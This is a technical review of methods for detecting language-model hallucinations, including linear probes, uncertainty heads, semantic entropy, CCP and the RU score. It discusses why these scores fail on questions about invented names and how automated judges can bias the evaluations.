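*p* = *σ*(*w* · *u*), with *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *u* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled answers, and *p* is the estimated probability of a hallucination. If the weighted sum *w* · *u* is 2, *p* is 0.88; if it is −2, *p* is 0.12. The probe can take its hidden state from the end of the answer or from the end of the question. Reading it from the question would allow a warning before the model has written anything.

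This form gives one number for the whole answer, so it has the same weakness as other such scores. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) apply probes to each token instead. They label the entities in long answers, such as names of people and products, as supported or hallucinated, and train probes to detect the hallucinated ones as the model writes. On long answers, including medical ones, their linear probes far outperformed uncertainty scores that need no training. Probes that also make small trainable changes to the model did better still. The method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes also detected wrong answers in maths, though they were trained only on labels for entities.

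Labelling entities is simpler than splitting text into facts, and suits biographies full of invented places and employers. But a false statement can contain only real entities. "He studied at Yale" names a real university even if he never went there, so the label for "Yale" depends on whether the labeller judges the entity alone or its connection to the person.

Trained probes don't always outperform semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues tested one that used the final hidden state to predict whether a short answer was right. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.687, about 0.1 below that of semantic entropy, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different data sets.

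Some internal scores need no labels. Agnimo and colleagues include several that use attention patterns directly, and others that measure how far a hidden state is from those in a reference set. The reference set takes extra work to collect, but nobody has to mark its answers as true or false.

### Uncertainty heads

An uncertainty head is a larger detector attached to a language model. Shelmanov and colleagues built one with about 10 million parameters. It mainly uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For each token in the answer, it takes the weights on the two preceding tokens, from all of the model's layers, and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It marks which tokens belong to the fact being checked, processes the whole answer, and outputs the probability that the fact is false. Adding the head doesn't change the language model or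 its answers.

Attention was more useful than hidden states. On biographies held back for tuning, a head that used attention and token probabilities had a PR-AUC of 0.642, while one that used only hidden states reached 0.582. Adding hidden states to the first head lowered its score to 0.589. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that hidden states carry a lot of information about the subject matter, which a detector can memorise instead of learning general signs of error.

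Mistral 7B wrote 3,300 biographies for the training data, and GPT-4o split them into 57,671 facts and labelled each one. This cost about $100 per model. The biographies were of fairly famous people, so that the model would get some facts right and others wrong. *Gaokerena* (2026), which uses the method in a Persian medical model, explains how the labels apply to single tokens. Tokens in a false claim get a 1, tokens in a supported claim get a 0, and all others, such as headings and punctuation, get a code that makes the training ignore them.

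Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head only on biographies but also tested it on seven other subjects. The table gives the PR-AUC for finding false facts in Mistral 7B's answers.

| Subject | Random | CCP | Detector using hidden states (SAPLMA) | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
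| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

A head trained on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B also outperformed CCP in other languages. It scored 0.54 in Chinese, 0.58 in Russian and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.44, 0.49 and 0.31 for CCP.

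These results are more encouraging than those of Srey and colleagues, who found that trained detectors often did no better than untrained scores on new kinds of questions. The labels may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o labelled both the training facts and the English test facts, so the head could score higher by learning how GPT-4o tends to label facts, an advantage CCP doesn't have. The test subjects were also all famous. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that heads work best on material like their training data, and a biography in which every fact is invented would be unlike most of the data they used.

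### What each method costs and who can use it

The methods differ in how much extra text the model has to write, what access to the model they need, and whether they require labelled examples.

| Method | Extra writing by the tested model | Access | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, including CCP | None | Token probabilities; CCP also needs likely alternatives | None |
| Semantic entropy, short answers | About ten answers | Text for the discrete version, token probabilities for the standard one | None |
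| Support from other answers, including LUQ | Five to ten full answers | Text | None |
| Semantic entropy by questions | 18 short answers per claim | Text | None |
| IUQ | Five full answers, plus questions, short answers and checks for each claim | Text | None |
| Probes | None | Hidden states | Labelled answers or entities |
| Uncertainty heads | None | Attention and token probabilities | About 58,000 labelled facts in the Mistral 7B example |

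Asking questions quickly adds a lot of computation. The biographies in the GPT-4 test had about seven claims each, so each biography needed roughly 126 short answers. Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47% more tokens than the graph-based method, but their total includes checking every claim against Wikipedia, which they needed only to evaluate the scores. Without that step, their figures imply an increase of about 81%.

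Internal scores take more work to set up than scores based on disagreement between answers, but much less computation to run. Shelmanov and colleagues found that their head increased running time by 4.9%, excluding the time needed to split the answer into facts. Anyone who switches to another language model has to train a new head or find an existing one. Shelmanov and colleagues have released heads for several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

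Probes and heads can't be used on closed models, such as GPT-6 or Claude, because the companies don't expose hidden states or attention. Scores based on token probabilities work only where the company returns those probabilities. Text-only methods still work, and of these, checking each fact against about five other answers has the best evidence relative to its cost. The NLI model that makes the comparisons is small enough to run separately.

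MulFactTrap already has five answers per question, so this method could compare one answer with the other four without further sampling. The 100-token limit would be a problem, though, because an answer cut off after a few sentences may not reach a fact that it would have confirmed if it were longer.

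## Why scores that work on ordinary questions fail on invented names

Many uncertainty scores that help detect wrong answers to ordinary questions perform at or below chance on questions about things that don't exist. The most direct evidence comes from Agnimo and colleagues, who tested 46 scores on four tasks with the same three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B).

### The same scores on four tasks

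Each task has its own definition of a bad answer:

- On questions about supplied documents, an answer is bad if human annotators found anything in it that the document doesn't support.
- On short factual questions, an answer is bad if it is wrong. The researchers left refusals out.
- On questions that call for long answers, an answer is bad if it falls below a cut-off that combines the share of its claims supported by Wikipedia with the number of supported claims.
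- On questions about nonexistent things, taken from HalluLens, an answer is bad if it treats the invented thing as real.

For the last three tasks, each model wrote one main answer by always choosing the most probable token, and a judge model labelled that answer. Each model also sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1.0 for the scores that measure disagreement. Many of the scores therefore mostly describe these ten samples rather than the main answer that was labelled.

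The table gives the ROC-AUC for nine of the scores, averaged over the three models.

| Score | Supplied documents | Short factual questions | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| LUQ, whole answers | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
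| Word overlap between samples (BLEU) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

Semantic density measures how well the samples agree in meaning with the main answer. SAR gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning, and treats a sample as more reliable if others resemble it. AttentionScore uses each token's attention weight on itself.

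Semantic density was among the best scores on short factual questions, but on questions about nonexistent things, it rated a random fabrication as more uncertain than a random refusal only 42% of the time. Anyone who relied on it would tend to trust the fabrications and distrust the refusals. Most of these scores also fell below 50% on supplied documents, so questions about invented names aren't the only ones that can reverse them.

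Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem. Reversed semantic density would reach 0.58 on nonexistent things but only 0.25 on short factual questions, and a chatbot has no label showing which kind of question a user has asked. Conditional pointwise mutual information, one of the 46 scores, illustrates the trade-off. It includes a heavily weighted correction that makes it behave much like reversed perplexity. For Llama 2 13B, it scored 0.75 on nonexistent things and 0.35 on short questions, while perplexity scored 0.25 and 0.55.

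The results behind these averages also differ widely between models. On nonexistent things, perplexity scored 0.55 for Mistral 7B, 0.49 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Llama 2 13B, so its low average comes almost entirely from Llama 2 13B. Semantic density scored below 0.5 for all three, at 0.43, 0.49 and 0.33 respectively.

Refusals were also uncommon. Of 2,000 questions about nonexistent things, Mistral 7B declined 125, Llama 2 7B declined 72 and Llama 2 13B declined 335. The figures for Llama 2 7B are the least certain, with a typical margin of about 0.04 either way. The choice of judge seems to matter less. Replacing the Llama judge with a Qwen model left the scores in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.906 across the models and the three tasks that used a judge.

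All three models are old and small, and they treated most of the invented names as real. A newer model that refuses more often could give different results, but nobody has repeated the comparison on one.

### A different meaning of "bad"

One possible explanation is that the test compares fabrications with refusals when the names are invented, but wrong answers with right ones on short factual questions. A score could correctly give every fabrication a high value and still do no better than chance (0.5) if it gave refusals equally high values.

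*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) gives evidence that these are separate problems. Wagner asked five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable questions and questions with no answer, many of them philosophical. For each question, he recorded the model's confidence in its answer, based on token probabilities, and its hidden state at the end of the question. He then trained a small classifier on the hidden states to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

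The table gives the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units where higher means more confident or more answerable.

| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from other answers, but it hardly distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The answerability score clearly separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it is almost the same whether the model was right or wrong.

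The other four models showed a similar pattern. Across all five, a classifier trained on confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.64 to 0.84 for telling right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the second task.

When Wagner retrained the classifier without any of the wrongly answered questions, it still placed them with the answerable ones. This suggests that the pattern did not arise just because the original training labels put right and wrong answers in the same "answerable" class.

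A more serious objection is that unanswerable questions use different words from answerable ones. A classifier that saw only the words of the question, with no language model, reached 0.87. To reduce this problem, Wagner also used questions that Reddit users had asked, half of which rested on a false assumption. On these, the word-based classifier fell to 0.59, and classifiers trained on hidden states fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Confidence was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58. The models' internal states therefore seem to contain some information about false assumptions that their confidence doesn't capture, though much less than the first test suggested.

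Wagner asked the models directly whether each Reddit question rested on a sound assumption, but this helped only a little. The ROC-AUC was 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth.

Neither of these tests used invented names. The one test that did, by Wagner, gave the opposite result. He asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions about made-up countries and well-known real ones, and confidence separated the two groups with a ROC-AUC of 0.90. He suggests that the model's confidence drops when it recognises a name as fictional, and that confidence scores fail mainly when a model answers with high confidence.

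This result is compatible with the poor scores on nonexistent things, because the two tests compare different answers. Wagner compared invented countries with real ones. HalluLens asks only about invented things, so its test compares those a model accepts with those it rejects. If a model's uncertainty scores are high for every unfamiliar name, they will be high for both of these groups. The scores would then separate invented countries from famous real ones well, but separate accepted inventions from rejected ones poorly.

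The 0.90 may also reflect how famous the real countries are, since the test included no obscure ones.

Wagner's solution is to set two thresholds, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is likely to be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, he limited the rate of answering unanswerable questions to 15% and the rate of wrong answers to 50%. Two thresholds met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on confidence.

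### Refusals can look uncertain

A model can decline a question in many ways. Suppose it answers two trap questions five times each. One is about an invented person, and the other is about "Penapis lusitanica", an invented species from HalluLens. The example answers below are made up.

| Question | Five sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Donald Robinette Biden Jr.? | Doesn't know the name (2), asks if the user means Joe Biden (1), asks for more context (1), suggests that he is a private individual (1) | 1.33 |
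| What is Penapis lusitanica? | A plant native to Portugal (4), a bee native to Portugal (1) | 0.50 |

The model fabricated nothing about the man, but semantic entropy is more than twice as high for him as for the species. A threshold of 1.0 would flag the refusals and miss the fabrications about the species.

The results for word overlap fit this explanation. Its ROC-AUC was 0.30, which means that in about 70% of comparisons, samples shared fewer words when the main answer was a refusal than when it was a fabrication. The reversal is much weaker for scores based on meaning. LUQ had a ROC-AUC of 0.45, and a score based on contradictions between samples reached 0.48. So the samples for refused questions seem to differ more in wording than in substance. But this is a conjecture, because Agnimo and colleagues didn't analyse how the models worded their refusals.

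The samples could also disagree because the model could easily have fabricated an answer instead of refusing. These models declined only 4% to 17% of the questions about nonexistent things. When the main answer is a refusal, several of the ten samples may well be fabrications, and a mixture of the two would get a high disagreement score. That score would accurately reflect the model's inconsistency, but it would still count against the method because the label depends only on the main answer. In MulFactTrap, a model tended to fabricate in all five of its answers about a name or in none of them, so such mixtures may be less common there.

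Agnimo and colleagues also compared each answer with a stock refusal, a paragraph that begins "No information is available about this". They used a separate model to measure how far the paragraph supported each answer. This score separated refusals from fabrications with an ROC-AUC of 0.66. The ROC-AUC would have been close to 1 if all the refusals had closely resembled the paragraph and none of the fabrications had, so either the refusals varied a lot or many fabrications contained similar caveats.

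Mahalanobis distance may also penalise refusals, but for a different reason. It measures how far an answer's hidden state is from the hidden states of the model's answers to 1,000 training questions on the same task. If the models accepted invented things as often on these questions as on the test questions, most of the training answers were fabrications, and a refusal would be unusual. The results fit this idea. The score was 0.18 for Llama 2 7B, which refused least often, 0.26 for Mistral 7B, and 0.60 for Llama 2 13B, which refused most often. With only three models, this could be a coincidence.

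P(True), the model's rating of its own answer, scored 0.26 for Mistral 7B, 0.39 for Llama 2 7B and 0.61 for Llama 2 13B. A model may rate a fluent description of an invented plant higher than "I don't know what that is" because only the description has the form of an answer.

### Fabrications can look certain

Fabrications can also get scores that are too low, partly because stock phrases such as "was born in" are probable under any name.

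Pointwise mutual information (PMI) partly tests this explanation. It compares each token's probability with and without the question. A phrase that is equally likely either way counts as uncertain, so PMI should do better than perplexity if stock phrases are the main problem. On nonexistent things, PMI scored 0.44 and perplexity scored 0.43. The test is weak because an answer usually repeats the invented name, so removing the question leaves much of the same information in the text.

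Disagreement scores miss fabricated details that a model repeats in every sample, and an invented name can make such repetition more likely by suggesting particular details. "Lusitanica" is Latin for "of Portugal", so a model that treats the species as real could easily say it lives there. "Donald Robinette Biden Jr." similarly suggests Delaware and politics. Ten samples could agree on these details even though the model has never seen either name.

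The contradiction score gives some indirect support for this. It reached 0.74 on short factual questions, where samples that name different people or dates contradict each other. On questions about nonexistent things, it was 0.48, so contradictions were no more common among samples for fabrications than among those for refusals. The same inventions may recur across samples. The samples may also differ without contradicting each other, as when one describes a plant's flowers and another its habitat, or the NLI model may miss contradictions in longer answers.

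Other studies have measured confident errors directly, but mostly on questions the model can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, began with trivia questions a model answered correctly every time. They then changed the text around each question, for example by adding an introduction from a child working on a school project, and kept the cases where the model now gave a wrong answer.

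One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the study used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still on the confident side of the threshold.

Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make this worse. In one setting, about 20% of the basic Mistral 7B model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9. The chatbots people use have had this kind of training.

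The confident errors weren't random either. Simhi and colleagues tested the same questions with two different introductions. For one Llama model, 27% of the questions that led to a confident error with at least one introduction did so with both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. Asking again in different words may therefore not expose a confident error.

These results don't show how often models are confident about invented names, because the researchers deliberately left out errors caused by missing knowledge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and whether it is confident.

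| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A fabrication about an invented person belongs in the bottom row. *HACK* calls it an uninformed guess if the scores are low. The study's headline figure, that 9% to 43% of errors were confident, describes errors in the top row, so it doesn't apply to questions about invented names.

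In one experiment, adjusting the model's internal activations as it answered corrected up to 22% of the errors it made despite knowing the answer, but less than 8% of those it made when it didn't know. A question about an invented name has no right answer for this method to recover.

Training may be another source of confident errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning during training and are rewarded if the final answer is right. When it is, the reward also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. For example, a model might reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still name Everest as the world's highest mountain.

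Researchers trained six open models on trivia and on questions about a set of stories, and collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and tested whether the model became more likely to choose it. The rate of choosing the false statement rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements the model had made about questions outside its training. Statements the model had taken back in its reasoning were reinforced just as strongly. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the reinforced falsehoods, by an average of 7.23 percentage points.

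Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a falsehood from a list doesn't mean a model would state it unprompted. But they found that the model's probability of writing the false statements also rose.

The link to invented names is indirect. A model can't have memorised a falsehood about a name someone has just made up, but it could apply one to a misspelled name, such as by repeating a false claim about Einstein when asked about "Albert Einstan". More importantly, this training might make models less willing to abstain in general, including on names they have never seen. The study measured abstention only for the falsehoods themselves.

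### Why a model answers at all

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model before it writes the first word. The study used ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Each set combined answerable questions with one unanswerable kind: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or questions that need several documents, one of which is missing.

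They divided the model's vocabulary into tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as the start of "I don't know", and all the others. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = *z*(best answering token) − *z*(best abstaining token),

where *z* is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting it to a probability. If the best answering token scores 12 and the best abstaining token scores 9, Δ is 3 and the model is inclined to answer. If the margin is negative, it is inclined to abstain. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

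The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81. But a model can still answer when its margin is lower than usual. The margin favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that determine the margin. They gave every attention head and every other processing block an adjustable gate, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. During training, they also applied pressure to open or close all the gates. They took the parts that resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2% of the components, to be the ones that determine the margin.

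The parts of the models that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers than the parts that favour abstaining. The researchers conclude that the inclination to answer builds up first and the later correction is often too weak to overcome it. When they moderately strengthened the abstaining parts, the share of unanswerable questions that the models were inclined to answer fell by about ten percentage points, but the share of answerable questions they were inclined to decline rose by about as much. Even extreme strengthening of the abstaining parts didn't eliminate unsupported answers, whereas strengthening the answering parts almost eliminated unnecessary refusals.

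This account could explain why token probabilities poorly predict whether a model should have answered. The doubt affects whether the model answers or declines. Once the model has started a sentence such as "Penapis lusitanica is a species of", the next words depend mainly on how such sentences usually continue, so they may all be highly probable. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this step, but they found that semantic entropy also poorly predicted whether a question was answerable, with a ROC-AUC between 0.42 and 0.60 for the ten models.

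They also didn't test invented names, where the model's uncertainty would have to come from the name itself. Earlier work they cite found circuits that recognise names and other entities, and linked hallucinations to misfires of these circuits. An invented name made from familiar parts seems well suited to causing such misfires. "Robinette" and "Biden" might be enough for a model to treat the whole name as known, though this is also a conjecture.

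### The scores that keep some signal

CCP, sequence probability and AttentionScore still work to some extent on nonexistent things, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.72. CCP beat chance (0.5) for all three models, scoring 0.71 for Mistral 7B, 0.64 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Llama 2 13B. Any general explanation of why uncertainty scores fail has to account for why these three partly work.

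All three scores tend to rise with the length of the answer. Sequence probability and this version of CCP multiply values over every token, and AttentionScore adds them up. A fabrication is usually longer than a refusal, so it can get a higher total even if each word looks more certain. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens with an average probability of 0.7, and a fabrication has 200 tokens with an average of 0.8, using geometric averages:

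| Answer | Perplexity | Negative logarithm of the sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 30 tokens | 1.43 | 10.7 |
| Fabrication, 200 tokens | 1.25 | 44.6 |

Perplexity ranks the refusal as more uncertain than the fabrication, while sequence probability ranks them in the opposite order. Llama 2 13B shows this pattern, with scores of 0.25 for perplexity and 0.76 for sequence probability.

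The same difference appears in other scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested with and without adjusting for length. These include CoCoA, which multiplies a probability-based score by the disagreement between samples, and Monte Carlo entropy, which averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers.

| Score | Short factual questions: unadjusted | Short factual questions: adjusted | Nonexistent things: unadjusted | Nonexistent things: adjusted |
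|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (adjusted form: perplexity) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Monte Carlo entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| CoCoA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Adjusting the scores for answer length lowers their ROC-AUC by at most 0.07 on short factual questions. On questions about nonexistent things, it lowers the ROC-AUC by 0.10 to 0.24, to below 0.5 for all three scores. Much of what the unadjusted scores detect on these questions therefore seems to be length. Counting the tokens in the answer is enough to give a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on the same questions.

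Length may not fully explain CCP's results. If the model could have declined in several equivalent ways, CCP should in principle disregard the uncertainty about which wording it would use, while perplexity would count it. However, the version in this study ignores context, so it may recognise few of these wordings as equivalent. Agnimo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of length and meaning on this task because too many answers had reached the maximum length.

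A test with short answers would leave smaller differences in length for these scores to reflect. MulFactTrap stops every answer at 100 tokens, so a fabricated biography can't be much longer than a wordy refusal.

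## Scoring by type of answer

Zhang and colleagues designed RU for questions where a model's token probabilities are a poor indicator of whether it has made something up. Before using any probabilities, the method sorts the answers into refusals, corrections and fabrications. It then turns the probabilities into a score with a formula that depends on the type of answer.

### The algorithm

1. Sample five answers to the question.
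2. Label each answer as a refusal, a correction or a fabrication.
3. Split each correction and fabrication into atomic facts.
4. Find the tokens in the answer that express each fact.
5. Compute the length-normalised probability of those tokens, or of the whole answer if it is a refusal.
6. Apply the formula for the label.

The length-normalised probability, *q* below, is again the geometric average of the token probabilities. The paper's only description of the normalisation is "norm", which usually has this meaning.

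| Label | What RU scores | Formula | Score if *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | 1 − *q* | 0.2 |
| Correction | Each fact | 1 − *q* | 0.2 |
| Fabrication | Each fact | *q* | 0.8 |

An ordinary length-normalised score would be 0.2 in all three cases. RU differs from it only on fabrications, where it reverses the score.

The reversal also changes which facts look doubtful. In the earlier example, "He practised law in Dover", the normalised probabilities are 0.71 for practising law and 0.63 for practising in Dover. If the sentence belongs to a correction, the uncertainty scores are 0.29 and 0.37, so the town looks more doubtful. If it belongs to a fabrication, the scores are 0.71 and 0.63, so the law career looks more doubtful.

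Zhang and colleagues report results for whole answers and for single facts. They don't say how they combine fact scores into one score for an answer, though averaging seems likely. Their ground truth is a verdict on each whole answer, and they don't explain how they graded single facts. If they gave each fact its answer's verdict, a fabricated answer with 12 facts counted 12 times in the fact-level results, and a refusal counted once.

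### How much the label decides

When *q* is above 0.5, answers labeled as refusals or corrections score below 0.5, and those labeled as fabrications score above it. The probability affects only how far the score is from 0.5.

Ranking a fabrication above a refusal is even easier. The fabrication gets the higher score if its *q* and the refusal's *q* add up to more than 1. For example, a fabrication with a *q* of 0.45 ranks above a refusal with a *q* of 0.8, because the refusal's score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

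Zhang and colleagues don't report how often *q* exceeded 0.5, but other work gives a rough idea. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the "branching factor", the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. For long texts, *q* is roughly 1 divided by this number. Llama models trained to follow instructions had a branching factor of about 1.3 on science and maths questions, so *q* would be about 0.77. For story writing, a set of similarly trained models had branching factors of about 2.2 to 2.4, so *q* would be about 0.42 to 0.46.

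An invented biography probably falls between an exam answer and a story. Zhang and colleagues used beam search, which would also have raised *q*. In their test, *q* was therefore probably above 0.5 most of the time, but not always.

Yang and colleagues also found that text tends to become more predictable as a model writes more of it, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. Even if all the facts in an answer were equally accurate, the later ones would therefore tend to get higher RU scores than the earlier ones in a fabrication, and lower scores in a correction.

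### A classifier more than a measure of doubt

RU is closer to a fabrication classifier with an adjustment for confidence than to a measure of the model's doubt. Agnimo and colleagues define uncertainty as a property of the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. RU also depends on the label, which for invented names comes partly from a Wikidata search. If someone added an entry for Donald Robinette Biden Jr. to Wikidata, the score for an existing answer could fall from 0.8 to 0.2 with no change in the model.

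*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) instead measures a model's uncertainty by how likely it is to give conflicting answers when asked repeatedly. Suppose one model gives "Dover" a probability of 0.2 as the invented man's birthplace and spreads the rest over other towns, while another gives "Dover" 0.95. The first model is more uncertain by this measure. If the other three tokens in "was born in Dover" each have a probability of 0.95, *q* is 0.64 for the first model and 0.95 for the second. Once both answers are labelled as fabrications, RU is higher for the second model, even though it nearly always repeats its answer. RU also doesn't compare the five sampled answers with each other, so it can't detect their disagreement directly.

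This matters less to a user who only wants a warning and has no reason to care whether it comes from the model's doubt or from a database. A fabrication the model was sure of is still false, and ordinary scores such as perplexity can do worse than chance here. RU fixes that problem when the labels are right and the probabilities are high enough, and it would then also meet Zhang and colleagues' threshold condition for fabrications and refusals.

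But this defence supports using the label more than it supports reversing the probabilities. Perplexity's poor result comes from comparing fabrications with refusals, and doesn't show that the more confident of two fabrications is worse. The reversal could do harm when a fabrication contains facts copied from a real person's life. If an answer about "Albert Einstan" mostly describes Einstein correctly but is labelled a fabrication by mistake, its true statements will probably get the highest uncertainty scores.

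Refusals can also be mislabelled. Suppose a model answers, "I'm not familiar with him. Could you tell me more?" The NLI model might not classify this as entailing the stock refusal, and the Wikidata search might return no matching person. The answer would then count as a fabrication, and a *q* of 0.9 would give it a score of 0.9, so a more confident refusal would produce a stronger false warning.

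### An advantage the baselines lack

RU uses a Wikidata search, which gives it information that the baselines don't have. CCP and the other scores in the comparison use the model's probabilities, with some help from an NLI model, but none of them looks up whether the person exists. Agnimo and colleagues also used a model with extra information, AlignScore, which compares answers with reference texts such as the stock refusal. They reported its results but left it out of their rankings of uncertainty scores.

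A simple search for the name in the question would be a fair baseline for RU. If Wikidata has no entry for "Donald Robinette Biden Jr.", software could warn the user before the model writes anything. Like RU's search, this would produce false warnings about real people who aren't in Wikidata, and it would need a rule for whether "Albert Einstan" matches Einstein. Without comparing the two, it is hard to know how much RU gains from examining the answer.

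RU may add little on questions about real people. If the search finds the person, the answer counts as a correction, even though there was nothing to correct, and RU becomes an ordinary length-normalised probability for each fact. If the search fails because the person is obscure, RU reverses the scores, so the facts the model has learned best look the most doubtful.

### When one model supplies the label and the ground truth

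Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of labelling answers. One is to prompt a model such as GPT-4 or Yi-Lightning, a method they call "relatively universal". The other is the stock refusal and Wikidata search, which they present as the method for invented names. They say only that they obtained the experiment's labels through "feature extraction", which probably means the search.

The ground truth came from Yi-Lightning's verdicts. If Zhang and colleagues also used Yi-Lightning for the labels, the test is partly circular, because the same model would have helped compute the score and then produced the verdicts used to test it.

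Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out how a judge's mistakes affect ROC-AUC. If the mistakes are unrelated to the scores, they pull every ROC-AUC towards 0.5 but shouldn't change the expected order of the scores, provided the judge is right more often than not. If the mistakes are related to a score, they can raise or lower its ROC-AUC relative to the others. Santilli and colleagues warn about using the same model as the judge and as part of the score, though they expect the effect to be limited when the judge makes few mistakes.

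Suppose half of the answers are bad, and a judge mislabels 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. Two detectors each have a true ROC-AUC of 0.90. One repeats the judge's verdicts, including the mistakes, and the other makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's. Their formula gives the first detector a score of 1.00 and the second 0.82 when that judge grades them, although they are equally good.

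RU's results can't be that circular, because its published ROC-AUCs on the trap questions range from 0.74 to 0.90. If the labels had matched the ground truth exactly and *q* had always been above 0.5, every ROC-AUC for whole answers would have been 1. Either the labels and the verdicts often differed, or many probabilities were low. The labels and verdicts could differ even if the same model produced both, since choosing one of three labels is a different task from judging whether an answer contains hallucinations.

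Researchers in this field often rely on an unchecked automated judge. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used one. Only 14 of those 61 compared the judge's verdicts with people's.

Ilia and Aziz also found that a judge's mistakes can make a good uncertainty score rank lower than it should. They had people mark short answers from four models, ranked seven uncertainty scores by ROC-AUC, and repeated the ranking with automated judges. The score that came first with human marks often fell to between fourth and sixth place with a poor judge. An unreliable judge could therefore have made RU look worse than it is. Human labels for the 385 answers would help show whether this happened, and a small team could read that many.

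### More facts, more uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues' second condition requires that the score always rise with the number of facts. They introduce it as a response to erroneous answers, so they may intend it only for fabrications.

The printed formulas don't meet the requirement even then. Suppose one fabrication has a single fact with a *q* of 0.9, and another has ten facts with a *q* of 0.8 each. RU gives the shorter one 0.9 and the longer one 0.8, whether the software averages the *q* values or takes their maximum.

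This happens because each formula normalises for length and scores one fact at a time, so the number of facts doesn't affect the score. Removing the normalisation would make things worse because RU uses the probability itself as the fabrication score. The product of many probabilities is close to zero, so a long fact would seem almost certain to be true.

Adding the number of facts to their average score always meets the requirement. In the example, this gives 10.8 for the ten facts and 1.9 for the single one. Adding up the fact scores would usually work too, giving 8.0 and 0.9, but it could fail because two facts that score 0.4 each add up to less than one that scores 0.9.

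However, applying that score to every answer would penalise long, accurate ones. It would be better to report the number of fabricated facts separately, as a measure of how much false information the user received.

### The missing experiment

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the most useful baseline, which would be the label alone, with 1 for a fabrication and 0 for anything else. They ran ablations (experiments that change or remove part of a method) only on the step that checks whether names are invented.

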